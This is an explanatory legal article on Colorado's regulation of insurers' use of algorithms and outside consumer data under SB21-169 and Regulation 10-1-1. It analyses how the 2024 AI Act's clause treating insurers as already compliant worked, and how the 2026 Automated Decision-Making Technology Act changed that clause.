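# Colorado's insurance AI rules (SB21-169) and the Colorado AI Act (SB24-205)

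## What do Colorado's insurance rules and its 2024 AI Act each require?

Colorado regulates insurers' use of algorithms through a 2021 statute, SB21-169, and rules the state's insurance commissioner writes under it. In 2024 the legislature added a general law on artificial intelligence, SB24-205 (the 2024 AI Act), which covered decisions about insurance, jobs, loans, housing and several other services. The legislature replaced the 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before its duties took effect, but the insurance rules are still in force.

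Suppose an auto insurer prices policies with a predictive model, and feeds the model each driver's credit score, shopping habits and readings from a phone app that tracks braking and speed. SB21-169 reaches this insurer because of the data, which comes from outside the traditional insurance file. The 2024 AI Act reached it because of the decision, since the model helps to set what a person pays for insurance. (A separate clause of the 2024 AI Act then treated insurers subject to SB21-169 as already compliant.)

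### The 2021 statute

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* bars insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It also bars them, "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner", from using outside data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates on these grounds. The effect of this second ban therefore depends largely on which rules the commissioner has adopted. The official bill page, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), gives the House vote as 41 to 23 and the effective date as 7 September 2021.

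SB21-169 depends mainly on its definition of unfair discrimination, which does not require intent. The definition includes using outside data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic, if the use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic and the outcome is worse than a "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice would justify, after accounting for the insurer's losses and underwriting costs.

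Suppose an auto insurer's use of credit scores leaves drivers of one ethnic group paying 15% more on average than other drivers. If their claims also cost about 15% more, the insurer has a good defense because the price gap matches the difference in losses. If their claims cost only 5% more, the insurer is probably violating the statute, though the statute doesn't set a number for "reasonable correlation". The commissioner must specify how insurers can show that they have tested for unfair discrimination.

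The statute's term for the outside data is external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), which means any source that an insurer uses to supplement traditional underwriting or other insurance practices, or to establish "lifestyle indicators". The statute's examples are credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, educational attainment, occupation, licensures, civil judgments and court records. "Insurance practice" includes marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims management, reimbursement methods and utilization management, which is an insurer's review of whether a patient needs a treatment.

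The statute does not cover title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies. Small businesses keep some protection, because it still applies to insurers that issue business owners' policies or commercial general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. The statute also does not prohibit traditional underwriting practices or require insurers to test them, unless they are included in the testing of a model that also uses ECDIS.

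Under SB21-169, Colorado's insurance commissioner must make rules by type of insurance and by insurance practice. Before adopting any, the commissioner must consult carriers, producers (agents and brokers), consumer representatives and other interested parties, in public meetings for the different types of insurance, and consider effects on insurers' solvency. No rule could take effect before 1 January 2023. The rules must make each insurer disclose which external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) it uses and how, maintain a risk management framework, report what the framework finds, and have an officer attest to the framework. They must also give insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model.

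The commissioner, who heads the Colorado Division of Insurance (the Division), may investigate any insurer's use of ECDIS, algorithms or predictive models, and insurers must cooperate. The statute treats the material the Division obtains this way as trade secrets. This material is exempt from open-records requests and subpoenas, and it is inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner can use it in enforcement and can publish aggregated or de-identified data.

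### Regulation 10-1-1

The Division started with life insurers, for whom its governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect on 14 November 2023. It then moved on to other types of insurance. Jason Lapham, a deputy commissioner, told InsuranceNewsNet (*Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance*) that the first health insurance rule would focus on governance and risk management and mirror the life rule. The Division had indicated the same for auto insurance.

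From 15 October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers individually issued life insurance, private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans. It defines external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) differently for each. For health plans, the term excludes a person's medical records. For auto insurers, it expressly includes telematics, the driving data that apps and in-car devices collect. The Casualty Actuarial Society pointed out that this brings usage-based insurance within the rule. The auto list omits occupation, although the statute's general list includes it.

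The auto insurer in the example must build a governance framework. Its board or a board committee oversees the framework, and senior management is responsible for strategy and receives regular reports. A group from legal, compliance, underwriting, actuarial, data science and other departments governs the data and models. Written principles and policies must cover design, testing, deployment and monitoring, and ensure that the data is credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose.

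The insurer must also keep an inventory of every ECDIS source, algorithm and model, with version control, a stated purpose and a description of the outputs, and explain any material change. It must document how it ranks risks and how it monitors model drift, which is the change in a model's performance as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. Its process for handling complaints must give customers the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The insurer must review the whole framework every year.

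When ECDIS or a model informs a decision to modify or deny a request to authorize care, health plans must also make a health-care provider acting for the insurer ultimately responsible for that decision.

An insurer that buys a model from a vendor must document how it selects and oversees vendors. It remains responsible for every requirement, including providing any documents the Division requests. The vendor may send those documents to the Division directly, which presumably helps when it does not want the insurer to see them.

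The filing dates differ by line:

| Filing | Life insurers | Auto insurers and health plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress report | 1 June 2024 | 1 December 2025 |
| Compliance report, with full documentation available on request | 1 December 2024, then yearly | 1 July 2026, then yearly |
| Statement that the insurer uses no ECDIS, if that is the case | Yearly by 1 December | Yearly by 1 December |

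The compliance report can be at most ten pages long. It must give the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement, and an officer must sign it to attest that the insurer complies. An insurer that cannot attest to this must file a corrective action plan. Penalties for breaking the rule include fines, cease and desist orders and loss of licence.

An insurer that uses no ECDIS, and no model that relies on it, is exempt from the governance duties but must still file a statement saying so. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* (2025) allows any format, as long as the statement is unambiguous and an officer signs it. An auto insurer that uses credit scores could not sign one, because credit scores count as ECDIS. An insurer that later decides to use ECDIS must submit a compliance report before it starts.

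SB21-169 protects people on many grounds, but the framework required by Regulation 10-1-1 only has to be designed to find unfair discrimination "with respect to race". The Division chose to keep this limit. An earlier draft of the amendment would have removed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025). The Division also dropped proposals to give customers a clear explanation of how ECDIS figured in an adverse decision and a process for correcting information.

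### The testing rule that does not exist yet

These governance requirements are meant to support quantitative testing. Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to remediate any unfair discrimination they detect through testing the Division prescribes, but the Division has not prescribed any tests.

The Colorado Division of Insurance released its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* for informal comment on 28 September 2023 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). The draft covers only life insurance underwriting, and Mayer Brown (2023) summarized it as requiring annual testing for discrimination by race or ethnicity.

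SB21-169 does not require insurers to collect applicants' race, so the draft would have them estimate it. They would use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, a RAND Corporation statistical method based on a person's names and location, with four categories (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white). The insurer would then run a logistic regression of approvals and denials on estimated race, with optional controls for policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use. A gap between any group and white applicants would matter only if it was statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and was at least five percentage points. A linear regression would test premiums per $1,000 of face amount, with a threshold of 5% above the average for all policies.

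An insurer that crossed either threshold would have to find the variables responsible. It would fit a model with every underwriting variable, fit it again with estimated race added, and compare the coefficients on each ECDIS variable. A coefficient that changes was partly standing in for race. For premiums, this is the standard omitted-variable problem. In the simplified case of one racial group, if *b* is a variable's coefficient with race in the model, *g* is the coefficient on race, and *d* is the slope of race on that variable with the others held fixed, then leaving race out changes the variable's coefficient from *b* to *b* + *gd*.

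Under the draft, any such movement makes the variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to remediate. This standard is severe for an insurer that reaches this step, because *gd* is almost never exactly zero in real data. The draft also doesn't use claims data, so its tests would find disparities, and variables that help produce them, without measuring whether a disparity exceeds what losses justify, which is the issue under the statute.

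Alvarez and colleagues note that the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented an alternative draft on 17 June 2024. The Division has adopted neither draft, and its guidance now gives less indication of when it will adopt a rule. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their testing in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said that later reports would need the description. The next version, of 10 June 2026, removed the end date for this exemption. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, auto and health insurers may all omit the description until the Division adopts a testing regulation for their line.

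Since July 2026, the auto insurer has been required to have an inventory, a governance group and a signed report, but no rule specifies how to test whether its prices discriminate. When SB21-169 passed, the Consumer Federation of America (2021) predicted that insurers would "have to prove" that their pricing does not unfairly discriminate against good drivers. The statutory ban on discrimination applies even without a testing rule, but insurers have no standard way to prove that they comply.

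SB21-169 does not exclude homeowners' and renters' insurance, group life, annuities, long-term care, disability insurance or the small-business policies, so it covers them. But Regulation 10-1-1 applies to only three other lines, so these do not have even the governance rule.

### The 2024 AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* became law on 17 May 2024. Its duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but they never did, because the legislature postponed them and then replaced the law with SB26-189, the 2026 Act (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). The attorney general's draft rules keep 1 January 2027 as the 2026 Act's start date, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

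As enacted, the 2024 AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets a listed service, or on its cost or terms. The list covers insurance, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing and legal services. The definition applied regardless of where the data came from, so a pricing model that used only the application form and the driving record could have counted as high-risk.

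The Act assigned duties to developers, which make or substantially modify a system, and deployers, which use it. Both had to take reasonable care to guard consumers against algorithmic discrimination that they knew their systems might cause or could reasonably have foreseen. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on a protected ground. Its protected grounds included several that SB21-169 omits, among them age, genetic information, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. A company that met the Act's specific requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

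The AI Act mostly required developers to share information. They had to give deployers documentation on a system's training data, limitations, evaluation and proper use. They also had to warn known deployers and the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination.

The AI Act required more of deployers, who needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had to complete an impact assessment for each system at least annually, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its data and outputs, its performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and monitoring after deployment. Deployers with fewer than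 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

The driver in the example would have noticed the consumer duties most. Before the insurer set the premium, it would have had to tell the driver that a high-risk AI system was involved, what the system was for and whom to contact. If the decision went against the driver, the insurer would have owed:

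- a statement of the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what type of data it used, from which sources
- a chance to correct wrong personal data
- an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the driver's best interest (for instance because delay might endanger someone's life)

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which classed violations as unfair trade practices. The attorney general could demand a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments. Deployers had 90 days to report any discrimination they discovered their systems had caused. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The driver could not have sued under the Act, but could still have brought any claim available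 under other law.

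## When did the 2024 AI Act treat an insurer as already compliant?

The driver in the example would probably have received none of these notices, reasons or appeals. Under section 6-1-1705(7) of the 2024 AI Act, an insurer was "in full compliance" with the entire Act if it was subject to SB21-169 and any rules made under it. This was true even if the insurer did not obey SB21-169. This is deemed compliance, in which a company counts as having met one law because it falls under another.

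### What the clause covered

The clause as enacted covered insurers, fraternal benefit societies (groups that insure their own members) and developers of AI systems that insurers use. It did not list an insurer's parent company or affiliates, or agents and brokers, so an independent agency that used AI to decide which customers to offer a policy would have needed to comply with the Act itself.

"Full compliance" covered every duty in the Act, including those of developers and deployers and the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. An insurer could still face claims under other laws, which section 6-1-1706(5) preserved.

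A company is "subject to" a law if the law applies to it, even if the company violates it. Suppose the commissioner found that the auto insurer's use of credit scores violated SB21-169. The commissioner could have penalized the insurer under insurance law, but the attorney general could not have added a case under the AI Act, because the insurer would still have been subject to SB21-169. Oddly, the wording meant that this insurer was in full compliance with the AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination.

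The phrase "any rules adopted by the commissioner" is less clear. It could mean that an insurer had to be bound by the statute and at least one rule, or by the statute and whatever rules existed, even if there were none. The word "any" favours the second, more generous reading. The difference matters for homeowners' insurance and the other lines that SB21-169 covers but Regulation 10-1-1 does not.

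### The stricter test for banks

Banks and credit unions had their own clause, section 6-1-1705(8). A bank was in full compliance only if a state or federal banking regulator examined it under published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI. The guidance or regulations had to be at least substantially equivalent to the Act, and had to require the bank to audit its AI regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination law and to mitigate any discrimination that the AI caused or could foreseeably cause.

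Neither clause depended on whether the company followed its own regulator's rules. A bank's rules had to be about as strict as the Act, while an insurer's could be much weaker. Colorado's insurance rules would probably have failed the bank test, because Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination and gives customers no right to correct their data or appeal to a human.

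Section 6-1-1705(9) put the burden of proof on any company that relied on an exemption in the same section. A bank would have had to show that its regulator's rules matched the Act. An auto insurer would only have had to show that it was an insurer and that SB21-169 applied to it, which is easy. (An insurer could also have argued that it carried no burden at all, since deemed compliance is not strictly an "exemption". This seems too clever, and an ordinary insurer would not have needed the argument.)

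Under section 6-1-1703(3)(e), a deployer that did not qualify as fully compliant could still have reused an impact assessment that it had completed for another law, if the assessment was "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one that the Act required. An insurer might have tried this with the documents it keeps under Regulation 10-1-1, which cover a model's purpose, outputs and monitoring, but an assessment that considered only race would have been hard to justify as similar. Successful reuse would have replaced only the assessment, so the insurer would still have owed customers their notices and appeals.

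### How the clause changed

The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), already listed insurance among the consequential decisions and included the provisions on the burden of proof and on reusing impact assessments. It had no special clause for insurers or banks, and neither did the Colorado Senate's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), a rewrite of the whole bill prepared for the Judiciary Committee.

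Both clauses appear in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), another full rewrite, which the bill's sponsor, Senator Rodriguez, offered at second reading. The insurer clause in this version was much closer to the bank clause. The legislature then rewrote it before passing the bill, and left the bank clause alone:

| | Insurers, in the floor amendment | Insurers, as enacted | Banks, in both versions |
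| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could qualify | Insurers and fraternal benefit societies | The same, plus developers of AI systems that insurers use | Banks, credit unions, and their affiliates and subsidiaries |
| What the company needed | A written AI programme that followed all of the commissioner's requirements | To be subject to SB21-169 and any rules under it | To be subject to examination under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI |
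| How strict the other rules had to be | Substantially equivalent to the Act, or stricter | No minimum | Substantially equivalent to the Act, or stricter, with audits and mitigation |

The rewrite made a large practical difference because Regulation 10-1-1 applied only to life insurers when the governor signed the Act in May 2024. Under the floor amendment, an auto insurer would have had no route to full compliance until the commissioner wrote AI requirements for it to follow. Even a life insurer would have had to argue that a rule focused on race was equivalent to an Act that covered more than a dozen protected grounds.

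The rewrite is also the best evidence of what the enacted words meant. Under the floor amendment, an insurer had to follow the commissioner's requirements, and those requirements had to match the Act. The legislature removed both conditions for insurers but kept the equivalence test for banks in the next subsection. A court would find it hard to read either condition back into the insurer clause.

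### Five test cases

The Act's duties never took effect, so these cases are hypothetical, but they show where the clause was clear and where it was not.

**An auto insurer's pricing model** is the easiest case. The company is an insurer, SB21-169 covers personal auto insurance, and the model uses credit scores and other ECDIS. Regulation 10-1-1 already applied to auto insurers before the Act's original start date. The text clearly favours exemption, because the clause granted full compliance without limiting it to matters that both laws address. The main argument against exemption is that SB21-169 protects people on fewer grounds, so the Act should still have applied to, for example, discrimination against veterans.

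**An insurer whose model uses no ECDIS.** Suppose another auto insurer sets prices with a model that uses only the application form and the driving record. The model could count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the insurance rules on outside data do not cover it. The argument against exempting this insurer is that SB21-169 does not apply to it in any way that matters, and that the legislature probably did not want to leave a high-risk model outside both sets of governance duties.

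The text still favours the insurer, because it is subject to requirements, even if they are light. It is bound by the general ban on unfair discrimination, must cooperate with the commissioner's investigations and must state each year that it uses no ECDIS. The case for exemption is stronger if the company uses ECDIS in another model, because the clause's condition applied to the company as a whole, not to each model.

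**Insurers in lines that SB21-169 excludes or that have no rule.** SB21-169 excludes title insurance, which protects property buyers against defects in ownership. The AI Act's clause applied only to insurers subject to SB21-169, even though it began with "an insurer" and didn't restrict the type. A company that sells only title insurance is not subject to SB21-169, so it would have had to comply with the AI Act when AI helped decide a home buyer's price. Insurers that sell only excluded commercial policies had less reason to worry, because the Act's consumer protections covered individual Colorado residents, not businesses.

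The clause is harder to apply to a company that sells both auto insurance and surety bonds, because SB21-169 applies to the company but not to its bonds. Read literally, the clause treated the whole company as compliant, including in its decisions about individuals who apply for bonds. A company that sold only surety bonds would have had no such protection for the same decisions. A court might have avoided this arbitrary result by limiting the clause to business that SB21-169 regulates, but the literal reading fits the wording better.

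SB21-169 covers homeowners' insurance, but no governance rule applies to it, so it is unclear whether homeowners' insurers qualify for an exemption that refers to "any rules". The argument against exemption is that SB21-169 works mostly through rules, so a homeowners' insurer has few real duties until the commissioner acts. On the other side, SB21-169's general ban on unfair discrimination already applies to these insurers, and "any rules" can include none. The text supports exemption, but less firmly than it does for auto insurers.

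Suppose the auto insurer uses AI to screen job applicants. The Act listed employment as a consequential decision, but SB21-169 does not cover hiring. Exempting the tool would not spare the insurer any duplicate work. It would give insurers an advantage over every other employer in Colorado, which is a good reason to think the legislature did not intend to exempt it.

The legislature used narrower wording in other exemptions. Section 6-1-1705(5) exempted a company that used a federally approved system only "insofar as" it used that system. The exemption for work on certain federal contracts, including those with the Department of Defense, did not cover high-risk systems used in employment or housing decisions. The insurer clause had no limit of either kind. The text therefore favours exempting an insurer's hiring, even though the policy case for doing so is very weak. A rejected applicant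 could still have sued under ordinary employment discrimination law. The clause would not have protected a parent company that did the hiring but was not itself an insurer.

The clause expressly covered the developer of an AI system "used by an insurer", such as a software vendor that sells pricing models to insurers. However, it also required that "the insurer, the fraternal benefit society, or the developer" be subject to SB21-169. The natural reading is that each company had to meet this condition itself. On that reading, an independent vendor would not have qualified, because SB21-169 places its duties on insurers and Regulation 10-1-1 holds the insurer responsible for what its vendors supply.

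This reading makes the words about developers almost redundant, because an insurer that builds its own model was already covered as an insurer. The legislature added the words after the floor amendment, presumably to help somebody. They would have a purpose if it was enough for a vendor's customer to be subject to SB21-169. That would also make practical sense, since the vendor would otherwise have had to supply documents for an impact assessment that the insurer did not need to carry out.

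But the generous reading goes too far if taken literally, because a vendor with one insurance customer would have been in full compliance with the Act for everything it sold, including tenant-screening software for landlords. A court could have limited the protection to systems that insurers use, but it would have had to add that limit itself. The grammar slightly favours the reading that the vendor was not exempt, and the vendor would have carried the burden of proof. This is the closest of the five cases, and a careful vendor would have prepared to comply.

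### Arguments for and against the clause

The best argument for the clause is that it spared insurers from running two similar compliance systems. Without it, an insurer with a governance framework under Regulation 10-1-1 would have needed a second risk programme for the same models, under a different regulator and a different definition of discrimination. The two definitions would often have led to the same answer, but insurers would have had to justify their prices to both regulators.

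There is also a case for leaving insurance to the insurance commissioner. To decide whether a price difference is unfair, a regulator needs to understand claims data and underwriting, and to consider whether a restriction could threaten an insurer's solvency. The commissioner's office already does this work, while the attorney general, who would have enforced the AI Act, has a much broader job.

The clause was also simple to apply in most cases, so most insurers would have known from the start whether they counted as compliant. Banks faced a test of substantial equivalence, which requires someone to compare two long sets of rules and may require a new comparison whenever either changes. The Act did not set out a procedure for this, so banks could have been unsure whether they met the test until the attorney general challenged them.

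However, the clause also exempted insurers from duties that had no counterpart in the insurance rules. The driver would have lost the Act's rights to notice, reasons, correction and appeal, and the complaints process under Regulation 10-1-1 offers much less. Avoiding duplication is a persuasive reason to exempt insurers from the Act's requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, but it does not justify removing rights that insurance customers had nowhere else.

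The clause would also have exempted a homeowners' insurer from the Act's governance duties, even though no governance rule from the commissioner applied to it. The auto insurer with no ECDIS would have been exempt too, and the commissioner's only governance requirement for it would have been its yearly statement. Because the exemption did not depend on what the insurance rules required, insurers had no reason to want stronger ones. The Colorado Senate's floor amendment would have given them a reason, because it would have exempted them only if the rules were as strict as the Act.

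The legislature could have avoided most of the duplication with a narrower clause. The clause could have accepted an insurer's governance framework in place of the Act's risk programme and impact assessments, but only for the models the framework covers, and kept the consumer rights in force. The provision on reusing impact assessments, in the bill from the beginning, already worked roughly this way.

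## What happened to the insurer provision when the AI Act was delayed and replaced?

The insurer clause stayed unchanged through two years of delays. The legislature rewrote the clause in May 2026, when it replaced the whole Act. The new version no longer covers insurers' hiring or their outside vendors, but it still gives the driver in the example no rights against the auto insurer.

### Two years of delay

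Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 AI Act but objected in his signing letter that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked the legislature to reconsider this before the Act's duties took effect.

The first attempt to change the Act was *Senate Bill 25-318*, which Senator Rodriguez, the sponsor of the 2024 Act, introduced in April 2025. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care and delayed the main duties until 1 January 2027. It would also have changed many of the exemptions in section 6-1-1705, but not the insurer clause. Banks would no longer have had to meet the substantial equivalence test, but their exemption would have applied only if their regulator required them to notify customers when they used a high-risk system on them. The bill set no such condition for insurers.

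The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) records that a Senate committee killed the bill on 5 May 2025, a week after its introduction, by postponing it indefinitely. Rodriguez made the motion himself, and it passed 5 to 2, according to the General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Technology and business groups testified against the bill, and the state bankers' association asked for amendments. The summary lists no insurance group among the witnesses, perhaps because the bill didn't change the insurer provision.

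In an August 2025 special session, the legislature delayed the start of the 2024 Act's duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and did not change the insurer provision.

In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged the 2024 AI Act in federal court, and enforcement stopped. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was continuing and enforcement was still on hold on 8 October. It describes the hold as applying to the 2026 Act, although xAI sued over the 2024 Act and the 2026 Act's duties had not begun, so it is unclear what the hold will mean after 1 January 2027. A court might well find the challenge moot once the 2024 Act is gone, unless xAI extends the challenge to the 2026 Act.

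The hold also covered a gap in the dates. The 2026 Act does not replace the old text until 1 January 2027, and it does not postpone that text's start date of 30 June 2026. The 2024 duties therefore formally applied for the second half of 2026, though they never took effect in practice. This made little difference to insurers, because the old clause still treated them as fully compliant.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB26-189, on 1 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The governor signed the bill on 14 May.

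### What the 2026 Act requires

*Senate Bill 26-189*, as signed, drops the AI Act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It mostly requires companies to give people information and a way to challenge decisions. It applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that the technology's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

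A landlord who uses a scoring system to screen tenants must give clear notice before using it on an applicant. A prominent public posting is enough. If the system helps produce a rejection, the landlord must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights and how to request more information about the system and its data.

The applicant can then ask how to obtain and correct their personal data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant evidence without simply defaulting to the system's output. The right to correction covers factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

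The rights are weaker for complaints about price. A higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than what similar customers pay and is likely to limit the person's access to the service. Even if the Act applied to the insurer, a driver who pays 5% more because of a credit score might have no claim under this definition, while a driver who can't afford the quote would have a much stronger claim.

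Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data, limitations and proper use. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing them. The Act does not create a new right to sue, but it leaves existing discrimination claims in place.

### The new insurer provision

The insurer provision is now section 6-1-1708. Under subsection (1)(a), insurers and affiliated entities that are subject to SB21-169 "are in compliance with this part 17 in the practice of insurance". Part 17 is the part of the Colorado statutes that contains the 2026 Act.

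Under the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an insurer and its affiliates complied "if the insurer and any affiliated entities are subject to" SB21-169. Read literally, this condition could have denied the whole group protection if one affiliate, such as a software subsidiary, was not subject to SB21-169. The Senate's amended version of 6 May already contained the final wording, which seems to test each company separately.

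The rewrite created a smaller problem. The words "that are subject to" directly follow "affiliated entities", so an insurer could argue that they limit only the affiliates and that every insurer complies automatically. This argument should fail because subsection (1)(b) sets out what an insurer must do if (1)(a) does not cover it, and there would be no such insurers if (1)(a) covered them all.

The reference to affiliates seems to help few companies, if any. SB21-169 places its duties on insurers, so an affiliate subject to it will normally be an insurer too and could have qualified on its own. A parent company that is not an insurer probably still falls outside the provision.

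The most important new words are "in the practice of insurance", a limit the old clause did not have. Many life insurers invest in apartment buildings, and under the old clause, an insurer that screened tenants with AI could have claimed the exemption for that too. Such an insurer must now give rejected tenants the same notices and reviews as any other landlord. The 2026 Act does not define "the practice of insurance", but a court could look to SB21-169, whose definition of "insurance practice" covers activities from marketing to claims management.

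Subsection (2) removes any doubt about employment. The Act applies in full when an insurer uses ADMT in hiring or other employment decisions.

An insurer still does not have to obey SB21-169 to benefit from the provision. Under the statute's text, it only has to be subject to SB21-169. The official summary of the 2026 Act suggests otherwise, describing the exemptions as applying "to the extent the entities comply with other legal obligations", but a court would follow the statute over the summary. An insurer that breaks the insurance rules could not use the provision as a defence in an insurance case, because under section 6-1-1709 complying with the 2026 Act does not excuse breaking another law.

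Subsection (1)(b) is harder to interpret. An insurer that does not qualify under (1)(a) must give the disclosure in section 6-1-1704(3), an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, but it is unclear whether the insurer owes anything else.

The provision may mean that such an insurer only has to give this explanation. Every deployer already has to give it, so (1)(b) would add nothing unless it replaced the Act's other duties. But (1)(b) does not contain the word "only", and when the same section removes duties for hospitals or medical devices, it lists the sections that do not apply. The explanation must also tell customers about their rights to correction and human review, which would be strange if they had no such rights. The first reading seems slightly more natural, but an insurer would be safer meeting the other duties too.

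### Which cases come out differently?

| Case | 2024 AI Act | 2026 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto insurer's pricing model | Exempt | Exempt |
| Insurer whose model uses no ECDIS | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Homeowners' insurer, with no governance rule | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Company that sells only title insurance | Owed every duty | Owes the explanation, and perhaps every duty |
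| Insurer's hiring tool | Probably exempt | Owes every duty |
| Independent vendor of pricing models | Probably not exempt | Not exempt |

The homeowners' insurer gains certainty because the new provision no longer mentions the commissioner's rules. The insurer only has to be subject to the requirements of SB21-169, which include the general ban on unfair discrimination. The company that sells both auto insurance and surety bonds can still argue that its protection extends to the bonds, since the test still applies to the company, not the product.

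The largest changes affect hiring and vendors. If an insurer's software rejects a job applicant, the applicant will have the right to an explanation and a human review, and the right to correct wrong data.

The insurer provision in the 2026 Act does not cover developers, which settles the least certain case under the original Act. A company that sells a pricing model to an auto insurer must give it the same documentation as any other customer. An insurer that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so it does not have this duty. The documentation could help insurers meet Regulation 10-1-1's requirement to oversee their vendors.

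Insurers will also find it harder to shift liability by contract. Under section 6-1-1707, a vendor and its customer share fault in a state discrimination case according to what each did wrong, and a contract term that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is generally void.

The text also no longer mentions fraternal benefit societies. The Act uses the insurance code's general definition of an insurer, so a society must now fit that definition. A society that sells life insurance to its members has a good argument that it does, but under the 2024 clause it did not need to make that argument.

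Banks lost the most, because the 2026 Act has no equivalent of their clause in SB24-205. Lenders can reuse the notices they send under federal credit laws, but only if those notices also contain what the 2026 Act requires.

### The second exemption for health insurers

Section 6-1-1708(3) separately exempts "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from all the Act's main duties except in employment decisions. Covered entities include health plans as well as hospitals and doctors, so a health insurer would be exempt even if SB21-169 did not apply to it.

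This exemption is much wider than the HIPAA exemption in the 2024 AI Act. The earlier one covered only AI-generated health-care recommendations that needed a provider to carry them out and were not high-risk, so a system that denied claims would not have qualified.

The new exemption also extends to a covered entity's business associates, contractors that handle protected health information for it. A vendor that reviews claims for a health insurer may therefore be exempt for that work, while a vendor that sells pricing models to an auto insurer is not. The Act contains no explanation for this difference.

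In return, covered entities must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with their other notices. It's unclear whether this duty applies to health insurers, because they have members rather than patients and subsection (1)(a) already treats them as complying with the whole of Part 17.

### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules early comments until 13 July 2026, a first draft for 11 August and a public hearing for 26 October.

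The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) keeps insurers' protection, because Rule 1.4 makes the rules subject to the Act's exemptions. An insurer would therefore have to follow the rules when it rejects a job applicant, but not when it prices a policy.

The draft would require companies to give fairly detailed explanations. A company could not simply cite its internal standards, though it could cite the person's credit score and length of employment. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A Colorado driver can expect to learn much less about a premium.

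The draft would also require insurance software vendors that build on other companies' systems to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on to their customers.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that it would make companies name their data sources, including individual data brokers. The draft would also presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

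Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organization, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility. Insurers had less to dispute because the statute itself exempts their insurance decisions, and the attorney general cannot remove that exemption by rule.

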